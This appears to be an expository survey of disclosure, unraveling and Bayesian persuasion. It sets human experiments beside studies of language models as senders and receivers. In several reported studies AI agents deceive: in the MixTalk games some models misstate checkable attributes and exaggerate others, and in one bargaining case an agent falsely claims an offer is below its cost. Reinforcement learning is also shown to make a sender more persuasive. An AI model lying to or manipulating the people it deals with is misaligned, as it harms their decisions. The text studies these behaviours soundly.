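A receiver that always assumes the worst does badly in Dye's setting. Suppose its loss is the square of its error and senders play their equilibrium strategy at p = 0.5. If the receiver treats silence as uninformative and guesses 0.5, its average loss per car is 0.005 higher than under the best response. If it assumes the worst and guesses 0, its loss is 0.121 higher, over twenty times as large a difference. The right amount of suspicion depends on how likely the sender is to have evidence, which a buyer's agent can often judge. A franchised dealer probably has the service history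 of a three-year-old car, while a private seller clearing out a relative's garage may not.

### People infer too little from silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015; journal version 2021) tested unraveling on 324 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, the computer randomly paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or withhold it. The receiver, who knew these were the only options, then guessed the number to the nearest half.

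If the secret number was b and the receiver guessed a, the receiver earned 110 − 20|b − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 20|5 − a|^1.4. Receivers therefore wanted an accurate guess, and senders wanted a high one. Some participants kept one role throughout, while others switched roles at random. One group learned the true number and their own payoff after each round, and the others got no feedback.

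| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

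Unraveling was mostly complete but stopped at 2. A receiver who read nothing into silence would have guessed 3. Actual receivers guessed lower, but without feedback their guesses were still about half a point too high. A sender with a 2 therefore did better on average by staying silent than by reporting it. Senders seem to have understood this, since in the fixed-role sessions they estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, which was almost exactly right.

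The receivers' beliefs were less accurate. They thought senders reported a 2 only about 27% of the time, so they overestimated how many of the unreported numbers were 2s and underestimated how many were 1s. In the sessions where people changed roles, those who were shrewd as senders were still naive as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task may be harder because receivers have to think about what a sender would have done with each possible number.

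As in the cheap-talk experiments, the equilibrium guess did not earn the most points. The payoff formula and the disclosure rates in the middle column give a rough average payoff for each fixed guess after silence. The best guess, 1.5, would have earned about 93 points. Assuming the worst and guessing 1 would have earned about 89, while taking silence at face value and guessing 3 would have earned about 75. Assuming the worst was only a small mistake because these senders always had something to disclose.

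Feedback corrected the receivers' guesses. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, the average guess after silence was 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, the average guess was still 2.18, while the true average was 1.59. Multiplying the stakes by ten left receivers' percentage losses about the same. Showing participants how often all senders had reported each number did not lower their guesses, so receivers seem to have learned from seeing their own errors one at a time.

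Jin and colleagues name houses and cars as purchases people make too rarely to get this kind of practice. An agent that buys one car for its owner and never learns how well it ran is in a similar position, regardless of what its model learned in training.

### More senders, more attributes, more outside information

Competition between senders might help receivers who don't become suspicious enough on their own. In *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019), two senders faced one receiver, who guessed both senders' numbers and picked a preferred sender. The preferred sender had a 75% chance of being the one who earned a payoff, and the other had 25%. Senders reported a 2 in 41% of cases, up from 25% with a single sender, and a 3 in 85%, up from 71%. Receivers earned more because fewer numbers were hidden. Their guesses about hidden numbers did not change significantly, even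 though they could now compare a silent sender with one who disclosed.

A seller that documents a car's engine but not its brakes leaves a visible gap. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether people notice such gaps. Half of their 120 students played the one-number game, and the other half played a version in which the sender had two independent numbers and could disclose both, one or neither. In the equilibria of the second game, a sender that discloses only one number is always hiding a 1.

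When senders had two numbers, they disclosed more bad news, reporting 33.4% of 1s and 2s, up from 16.5%, because they expected receivers to see through a partial disclosure. But receivers did not see through it. In both versions, their guesses after silence stayed close to 3, the average they would have expected if they had known nothing about the sender's choice. They were even less suspicious than the Harvard participants, and seeing a disclosed number next to the blank did not make them more suspicious.

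Giving receivers outside information can leave them knowing less than they would have without it. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) added a public signal correlated with the sender's number, much like a price guide or star rating. When the signal was favourable, receivers' guesses after silence rose towards it, and senders disclosed less. The loss of information was greatest at intermediate correlation, where the signal was good enough to move beliefs but too noisy to replace what senders had stopped disclosing.

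A sender can also mislead by choosing which evidence to show, which leaves no obvious gap. For example, a seller might have ten independent readings, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and show only the highest. On average, the highest reading is 0.91, while the average of all ten is 0.5. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied such selection in an experiment on verifiable evidence and found that it often distorts communication more than outright concealment does. Some senders were reluctant to deceive and revealed more than the theory predicts.

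The same unraveling inference applies to a true statement that is weaker than it could have been, because the missing stronger statement is like a missing document. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. A vigilant listener considers what else the investigator could have truthfully said. If most patients had improved, a biased investigator would have said "most", so "some" suggests that most did not.

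Fang and colleagues built mathematical models of a vigilant listener and of a credulous one that assumes the speaker is trying to inform. The vigilant listener inferred the truth more accurately, even from a speaker whose only aim was to persuade, but took longer to do so. The credulous listener learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but other speakers could easily mislead it.

### MixTalk

MixTalk, a game by Mahmud and colleagues that mixes checkable and uncheckable claims, is the best available test of how language models treat omissions. The sender knows 12 attributes in the small setting or 24 in the large one, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them. In the used-car version of the small setting, the checkable half includes the title, the service record and the mechanical condition, and the uncheckable half includes expected reliability and real-world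 fuel economy.

The sender makes claims about as many attributes as it likes, paying for each claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. On some attributes it gains when the receiver's estimate is accurate, and on others when the estimate is high. The receiver may then make between 2 and 4 checks in the small setting, or between 3 and 8 in the large one. Each check has a price, and some are unreliable. Finally, the receiver must estimate every attribute, including those the sender left out.

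The sender and receiver both know the payoffs, the available checks and how the attributes tend to go together. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender earns nothing from persuasion and the receiver gets a perfect accuracy score. Mahmud and colleagues tested every combination of five sets of rules and three stories (recruitment, insurance claims and used cars) at each size. Five models played both roles, and every sender met every receiver in 90 episodes per size.

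A receiver's score is its accuracy minus the cost of its checks. These are the results for the small setting:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Score | Scepticism | Paranoia | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
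| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The last three columns describe how a receiver treated the message. Each attribute has a weight that reflects its importance to the receiver, and the weights add up to 1.

A receiver rejects a claim when its final estimate differs from the value claimed. *Scepticism* is the total weight of the rejected claims, and *paranoia* is the weight of the rejected claims that were true. Subtracting paranoia from scepticism gives the weight of the false claims rejected, which was 0.34 for GPT-5 mini and 0.37 for both Grok and GPT-4.1 mini. These figures are fractions of the weight of all claims, true and false. GPT-5 mini's paranoia of 0.22 therefore means that it rejected true claims carrying 22% of the total weight. The share of true claims it rejected must have been higher,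 since some claims were false.

*Pessimism* measures how far the receiver's estimates of the attributes that the sender left out fall below the average values expected before any message. Each difference is multiplied by the attribute's weight, and the results are added. A positive total means that the receiver marked omitted attributes down overall.

The receivers differ little in accuracy, which ranges from 0.83 to 0.86 in the small setting and from 0.75 to 0.77 in the large one. Most of the difference in scores comes from how much the models spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini, the only one of the five that does not reason before answering, spent about half of the maximum possible amount and was no more accurate for it. In the large setting it scored 0.02, while the others scored between 0.40 and 0.57. Its low score therefore reflects overspending and is little evidence of credulity. It might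 have been credulous without checks, but the tournament did not test this. Grok also overspent, though far less, and improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave it a prompt based on the best receivers' checking habits.

Even the accuracy figures need careful interpretation, because exposing a single lie earns full marks on every attribute. No receiver in the tournament played without reading the message, so we also cannot tell from the scores how much the senders' messages helped or hurt.

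### Skill as a sender and skill as a receiver

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that competence in the two roles is "largely inverse". Their Bradley–Terry ratings, which estimate strength from head-to-head results, are as follows when averaged over the two sizes:

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 |
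| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Among the first four models, the rank correlation between performance in the two roles is −0.8. But GPT-4.1 mini comes last in both roles, and including it moves the correlation to +0.1. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off between persuading and judging. The result is still a reason to test models separately in each role, because Kimi would look strong if tested only as a sender.

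In the small setting, Kimi and Grok misstated checkable attributes and exaggerated uncheckable ones. This worked less well for Kimi in the large setting, where receivers caught it more often. Gemini relied on omission. It left out attributes that carried 52% of the weight in the small setting and 77% in the large one, and its statements scored only about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness. GPT-4.1 mini told no lies and omitted about as much as Gemini in the small setting. It still earned 0.47 there as a sender, not far behind Kimi's 0.53, so lying does not seem to have helped much when the receiver could check.

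### How the models treated omitted attributes

The pessimism scores are low throughout. In the small setting, they range from 0.03 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.10 for Grok. In the large setting, the receivers barely penalized omissions, with scores of 0.00 for Gemini, −0.01 for Kimi and −0.02 for GPT-4.1 mini. A negative score means a receiver rated omitted attributes slightly better than average.

The drop in pessimism is more striking because senders omitted more in the large setting. Averaged over the five senders, omitted attributes carried 28% of the weight in the small setting and 59% in the large one. Pessimism is summed over omitted attributes, so a receiver that was equally suspicious in both settings should have scored higher in the large one.

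Dividing the small-setting scores by 0.28 gives a markdown of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points for a typical omitted attribute on the scale from 0 to 4. This estimate is approximate because the omission figures use the sender's weights and the pessimism figures use the receiver's. Human receivers in Jin and colleagues' study deducted about 0.7 points for silence on a scale of the same width, which was less than they should have deducted.

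The right markdown for silence in MixTalk is unknown, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models were more credulous about it than people. In the Harvard game, disclosure was free, so a sender had a reason to hide a number only if it was bad. A MixTalk sender pays for every claim and may leave out a good attribute to save money.

Suppose quality θ again lies between 0 and 1, and the seller always has proof but must pay c to present it. If sellers with cars below some quality t stay silent, the average quality of those cars is t/2. A seller exactly at t is indifferent between earning t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent, and the receiver should value their cars at 0.1. With a cost of 0.2, the receiver should value silent sellers' cars at 0.2. At 0.5 nobody discloses, so silence carries no information and the right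 estimate is the prior average of 0.5. The correct markdown from that average falls from 0.5 when disclosure is free to zero when it costs 0.5.

MixTalk's attributes have different costs and weights, and for some of them the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be accurate. The sender can safely omit one of these attributes when it is close to its expected value, and the receiver should not lower its estimate in response. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for the full game.

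The pessimism score also mixes inference from silence with inference from what the seller discloses. The attributes are correlated, so a strong service record is evidence of good reliability even if the seller never mentions reliability. A receiver might lower its estimate of reliability because of the silence and raise it by the same amount because of the service record, which would give a pessimism score of zero.

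The instructions may have lowered the scores too. Mahmud and colleagues told receivers to estimate omitted attributes from the prior structure and any checks, and to fall back on the prior default if they had "no relevant information". A model could easily treat silence as having no information, which is the face-value reading. The prompt included a warning that the persuasive statement might be strategic, but no similar warning about omissions.

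The most direct test would compare the receivers' estimates of omitted attributes with their true values. If the true values were on average well below the estimates, the receivers were too trusting. The pessimism score cannot show this because it compares the estimates only with the prior average.

### No checking, and guaranteed truth

Mahmud and colleagues tested how much the possibility of checking matters by replaying the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. The first removed all checks and made claims free, which turned the game into cheap talk, and Grok misstated and exaggerated far more. The second gave the receiver the true value of any attribute the sender disclosed. Grok then largely stopped lying and instead revealed the favourable attributes and omitted the rest.

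GPT-5 mini was most accurate when the sender's statements were guaranteed to be true, less accurate in the ordinary game and least accurate with no checking. Reliable evidence therefore helped the receiver even though the sender hid more in response. But verifying a sender's statements doesn't reveal what it leaves out, and a buyer that has prevented lying should expect more omissions.

GPT-5 mini's pessimism instead rose as the sender's claims became less credible. Unraveling would suggest the reverse, since silence is most informative when the sender could have disclosed a fact the receiver was bound to believe. The model may have become generally warier as claims became less reliable, without inferring what silence meant under each set of rules. However, the change in costs makes the comparison harder to interpret. Claims were free only in the variant without checks, so cost could not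 explain a sender's silence there, and some extra pessimism may have been justified. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models.

Jin and colleagues' game would test a language model as a receiver more cleanly, because disclosure in it is free, truthful and always possible. When the sender is silent, a receiver that reads nothing into it guesses 3, while one that follows the unraveling argument to its end guesses 1. Adding a stated chance that the sender never saw the number would show whether the model guesses higher when silence has an innocent explanation, as it should under Dye's analysis.

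## Signals designed in advance to steer a decision

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. For example, a dealer might promise to publish every test result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a sender gains from this commitment when the receiver knows the rule and reasons correctly. The sender can often gain a lot, even though the receiver is never fooled.

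### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both know that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gains 1 from a correct verdict and nothing from a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gains 1 from any conviction. He chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report whatever the investigation finds.

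If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it reveals everything, she convicts 30% of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report says "guilty" | Report says "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

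Half of the 60 defendants reported guilty really are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. At a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, but the prosecutor can make her prefer to convict by mislabelling slightly fewer innocent defendants.

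The same method works for the used-car dealer, whose buyer starts with a 0.5 probability that a car is good and needs 0.7 to buy. If a test passes every good car and three in seven bad ones, a car that passes has a 0.7 probability of being good. The dealer then sells about 71 cars out of 100, and the buyer breaks even on average. The dealer would sell 50 with full disclosure and none if the buyer had only the dealer's word.

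### Beliefs must average to the prior

The receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior:

P(report 1) × P(guilty | report 1) + P(report 2) × P(guilty | report 2) + … = P(guilty)

For the prosecutor's investigation, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The rule holds because every guilty defendant gets some report, so the guilty defendants across all reports add up to the original total. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that Bayes' rule puts no other constraint on the posteriors.

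The averaging rule also limits the prosecutor to a 60% conviction rate. The judge convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability q, her average posterior is at least 0.5q. That average must equal the prior of 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. More generally, if the prior p is below the threshold t, the highest possible conviction rate is p/t.

For other problems, one can plot the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief, then draw the lowest curve that lies on or above the plot and never bends upwards. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

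The prosecutor's gain over revealing nothing is therefore 2p for any prior p below 0.5. It drops to zero at 0.5, where the judge would convict anyway. A committed sender can change how often a Bayesian receiver takes an action, but can't change her average belief.

### When the judge is worse off

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30 of every 100 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70% of the time. She cannot do worse with the prosecutor's report than without it, because she could always ignore it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Information Bargaining* that persuasion never lowers a Bayesian receiver's expected payoff. In this example, persuasion doesn't raise the judge's payoff either, so only the prosecutor benefits.

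The judge now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. She is no worse off only because she considers the two errors equally bad.

A judge who neglects the prior loses this protection. A model by the economist David Grether describes such mistakes, and Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. It raises the prior and the strength of the evidence to separate powers, α and β. In terms of odds,

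judged odds of guilt = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

Bayes' rule is the case where both powers are 1. An α between 0 and 1 means the judge gives the prior too little weight. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 1. The prior odds of guilt are 3/7, or 0.43, but the judge treats them as √0.43, or 0.65. She still acquits without a report, but a "guilty" report will now convince her even if the investigation mislabels 65% of innocent defendants as guilty.

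The opposite mistake, updating too little, can help the judge. Suppose a stubborn judge moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. She convicts only when the correct posterior reaches 0.7, so a prosecutor who knows this has to design a more accurate investigation. The table shows the prosecutor's best design for each judge.

| Judge | Innocent defendants reported guilty | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
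|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Gives the prior too little weight (α = 0.5) | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Moves only halfway | 18% | 43% | 87% |

Stubbornness helps the judge here because the prosecutor knows about it and adapts the investigation to it. If the prosecutor had designed the investigation for a Bayesian judge, a stubborn judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time.

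### What commitment requires

Lin and colleagues divide commitment into three parts. The sender chooses its rule before learning the facts, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it. A sender might do this to protect its reputation over many encounters, or because an institution requires it, such as a school with a fixed grading policy.

Without commitment, the game is cheap talk. The prosecutor would report "guilty" whatever he found, and the judge would acquit everyone.

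A shopping agent that reads a product description usually doesn't know how often the seller would have written the same words about a bad product, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as it would have without the description. For example, if the judge believes that the investigation mislabels three in seven innocent defendants when it actually mislabels all of them, she convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time.

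### Models that know the sender's rule

Lin and colleagues tested whether language models can reason about a rule that the sender has announced. In one task, a professor chooses which students to recommend to an employer, who decides whom to hire. A third of the students are excellent and the rest are weak. The professor gains 1 for each student hired. The employer gains 1 for hiring an excellent student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. In theory, the professor should recommend every excellent student and just under half of the weak ones, so that the employer's average gain from hiring everyone recommended is just above zero.

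The team ran five models through 62 settings with known solutions and measured the correlation between their results and the theory. Only the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, met the standard for reasoning ability, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.49, DeepSeek-V3 0.36 and GPT-4o mini 0.28.

This is weak evidence about how well the models read signals, because only 6 of the 62 settings involved persuasion. The other 56 were bargaining problems, such as splitting coins. In a mathematical version of the persuasion task, the prompt also included both sides' expected payoffs and described the option of calculating a posterior and responding to it, so the receiver mainly had to do arithmetic.

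As a receiver, o3 usually accepted the sender's scheme. It did so in 31 of 36 runs across the three persuasion settings where the pair interacted only once. It lost little by refusing in the other five, because the sender's best scheme gives the receiver almost no benefit.

Bargaining over the rule made more difference. In the long-term mathematical version, the sender earned 0.66 of a possible 0.67 when it always made the proposal. When the two took turns proposing and the receiver could also demand a more honest scheme, the last proposer's average payoff fell to 0.49. Lin and colleagues conclude that much of the sender's advantage comes from proposing first rather than from its private information.

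### Free text with no commitment

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the prosecutor's game in ordinary prose, with the same prior of 0.3. Its prosecutor selects from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. To represent commitment, the team gave the judge a copy of the instructions that shaped the prosecutor's messages. An algorithm then repeatedly revised both sides' prompts in search of better strategies.

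Removing the commitment hardly changed how often the prosecutor described an innocent defendant as guilty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated play may take the place of commitment by making the prosecutor care about its reputation. Another possible reason is that the copied instructions covered style, such as a positive tone. The judge could learn little from them about how often the prosecutor would describe an innocent defendant as guilty, which she needs to know to apply Bayes' rule.

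Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also start from Bayesian persuasion, but their senders write free text without committing to a signaling scheme. They took 475 cases from four collections of human debates and arguments. A receiver model rated its support for a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and a sender tried to raise that score with either one message or three rounds of messages. The persuasion gain is the average change in the score.

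Against the receiver Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. The small model Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.02 and 0.23.

The choice of receiver mattered even more when there was only one message. These are the gains for two senders, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B:

| Receiver | DeepSeek-R1, one message | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds | Llama-3.2-3B, one message | Llama-3.2-3B, three rounds |
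|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

The small sender moved Mistral by 1.21 points with a single message, far more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. Mistral seems to shift towards almost any argument. When DeepSeek-R1 was the sender, Llama moved less than Qwen after one message but more after three rounds. A test with one message could therefore make a receiver look more resistant to a strong sender than it is.

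Training can also make senders more persuasive. Cheng and You trained the small sender by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, with Llama-3.1-8B as the only receiver. The sender's three-round gain against that receiver rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain against Mistral, which was not used in training, rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67.

In theory, persuasion works best at intermediate priors, because a strongly opposed receiver is hard to move and a supportive one already agrees with the sender. In the experiments, receivers with medium to high initial confidence in a claim generally moved more than those with low confidence. Cheng and You consider this a close match to the theory. The smaller movement at low confidence supports the prediction about opposed receivers, but large gains at high confidence would be harder to reconcile with the theory, since the effect should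 weaken there.

If the stance scores track belief, the averaging rule implies that a well-calibrated Bayesian receiver who knows the sender will argue for every claim should show an average change near zero. This receiver would raise its scores on some claims and lower them on others, because a poor argument from a determined advocate is evidence against the claim. The average rise of 1.27 points therefore suggests that Llama did not discount the arguments enough for the sender's aim.

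This is not conclusive, because a stance can jump at a threshold just as a verdict can, and the receiver may have started out too opposed to claims with good arguments behind them. Forty-five people who reviewed 149 transcripts from this pair of models also found the changes broadly reasonable in direction and size. Many of the claims have no agreed answer, so the gains are a better measure of persuadability than of credulity.

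### Simulated judges and human ones

To compare language models with models of human judgement, Cheng and colleagues built a persuasion game from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into pieces of evidence and revealed them over three rounds to a language model acting as the court. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one version and last in the other.

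Without instructions on how to update their beliefs, the larger models behaved roughly like Bayesians. In trials where the pieces of evidence were approximately independent, their beliefs correlated moderately with a direct calculation using Bayes' rule, while smaller models followed it less closely. People depart from Bayes' rule more systematically, for example by neglecting base rates or resisting conclusions they dislike. A model without such instructions may therefore be a poor substitute for a human judge in a persuasion experiment.

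All the models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first. Cheng and colleagues compare this to the human tendency to discount later evidence that contradicts an early conclusion. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect. A sender could exploit the effect without hiding or falsifying any evidence.

Some of the difference between the two orders of evidence is consistent with Bayes' rule. When instructed to update as a Bayesian, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after the first round if the incriminating evidence came first, and in 21.9% if it came last. It had seen different evidence in the two versions at that point, so a perfect Bayesian would also have given different verdicts. A gap violates Bayes' rule only if it remains after the final round, when all the evidence has been revealed in both versions.

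The team also gave the models equations for human-like errors. An instruction to under-react to evidence cut GPT-5's first-round conviction rate from 87.0% to 26.1% when the incriminating evidence came first. The same instruction failed with GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate rose from 93.5% to 97.5%, so the effect has to be checked for each model.

The closest comparison with real people used verdicts from 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. The team fitted Grether's model to each session's verdicts and put the resulting values into the prompt. The stronger language models matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better with these values than when asked to play a judge with a given persona. This shows that Grether's model captures something about human decisions, but it doesn't measure whether people or language models are easier to mislead.

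### When a platform decides what agents learn

Information design also includes cases where a third party, such as a marketplace, decides what each side will know. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, usually pairing each with a copy of itself. In the main trading game, two agents trade two kinds of goods in up to eight messages. Both see who owns what, but each knows only its own value for each unit.

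The platform reveals nothing about the other agent's values, reveals only which good that agent prefers (coarse disclosure), or reveals the exact values (full disclosure). Everything it reveals is true. The table gives the two agents' combined gains as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
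| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trade from the rankings, so exact values could improve their trades very little. But the values let each agent see how far it could push the other. In markets where the second agent had more room to push, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total, up from 0.63. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna also made more such counteroffers, but its better trades outweighed them.

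Full disclosure was more useful in complex markets. With ten kinds of goods, it raised combined gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure lowered combined gains for nine of the ten models, because sellers asked higher prices and most models' buyers offered less, so some profitable trades failed. The models ran at low reasoning effort in all the main experiments, and more reasoning might change these results.

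The platform can also give exact values to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models, using a third copy of each model as the mediator to propose a trade that required both agents' acceptance. The mediator came close to the maximum gains when it had full information, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better when their information was coarse.

When the platform reveals little, agents have to rely on what they tell each other. In one bargaining session, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the buyer then estimated the seller's cost as "likely somewhat above 25". It raised its offer to 26, which the seller also refused, and both lost a profitable trade. In this single case, the buyer took a self-interested claim about cost largely at face value.

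Erdogan and colleagues also tested giving information to only one side in bargaining over a single item. With a limit of two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. They compared giving exact values to the seller alone with telling both sides only whether a profitable price existed. When the seller named the price, having the exact values raised its average gain for all ten models. When the buyer named the price, the seller's gain was unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

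An agent that names the price can use the other side's limit to ask for almost all the gain from a deal, but an agent that can only accept or refuse cannot. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. A seller who knows the buyer's limit and goes first can ask for 79. If the buyer goes first and offers 45, the seller knows the buyer would have paid more, but refusing means losing a profit of 5.

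In the auctions, where everyone names a price at the same time, the informed side had the advantage. With all four models tested, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only buyers knew the exact values, and a larger share when only sellers did.

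## How far models discount a speaker's motives, compared with people

Outside Crawford and Sobel's model, receivers usually have to infer a sender's bias from clues. If a neighbour recommends a credit card and will collect a $100 referral bonus, the listener has to judge how much the neighbour wants the money and how much they care about the listener. Psychologists call this motivational vigilance and distinguish it from judging a speaker's competence.

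In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) worked out how an ideal listener would combine these clues. Wu and colleagues compared language models with this ideal listener in three experiments that ranged from a counting game to real advertisements.

### A listener who reasons about motives

The model extends a theory of conversation called Rational Speech Acts, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why the speaker chose those words. Most earlier versions assumed the speaker was either fully cooperative or fully deceptive, but Oktar and colleagues allow for anything in between.

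If the listener takes option a, the listener gets a reward R_L(a) and the speaker gets a reward R_S(a). The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

The weight λ represents the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's reward, and one with λ = 0 cares only about its own.

The speaker then considers how a face-value receiver, which the model calls a literal listener, would react to each possible message u. The probability that this listener takes option a after hearing u is π(a | u). The speaker favours messages with a high expected joint reward:

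P_S(u) ∝ exp{β × Σ_a R_joint(a) π(a | u)}

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message, from choosing at random when β is 0 to almost always choosing the best one when β is large.

The vigilant listener reasons backwards from the message it has heard:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The listener again uses Bayes' rule. For each combination of rewards and benevolence it thinks possible, it multiplies the prior probability by the chance that such a speaker would have sent this message. It then adds up the results over the speaker's possible rewards and benevolence to estimate how good the recommended option is.

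Suppose two credit cards, A and B, are each equally likely to be good (worth 1 to the listener) or bad (worth 0), independently of each other. The literal listener signs up for whichever card the speaker recommends. A stranger has a benevolence of 0.2 and a romantic partner 0.8, and the speaker may get a bonus for card A worth 1 to them. Let β be 10, as in Oktar and colleagues' simulations.

If A is good and B is bad, a stranger with no bonus gets a joint reward of 0.2 from recommending A and 0 from recommending B, so the stranger recommends A with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. The first four rows of the table give this probability for every case, and the last row gives the listener's conclusion after hearing A recommended.

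| | Stranger, no bonus | Stranger, bonus | Partner, no bonus | Partner, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good, B bad | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both good | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Both bad | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| A bad, B good | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability that A is good, given the recommendation | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

A stranger with a bonus recommends A almost regardless of the facts, so the listener learns nothing from the recommendation and stays at the prior of 0.5. A partner with the same bonus still avoids A when only B is good, so the recommendation remains useful. The bonus lowers the listener's estimate by 0.19 when the speaker is a stranger but by only 0.07 for a partner.

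In the level-k terms Cai and Wang used, this listener is a level-1 receiver because it assumes the speaker expects to be believed. Its conclusions are rational only if that assumption is right, since a speaker who foresaw the listener's suspicion might choose different words.

### How people weigh motives

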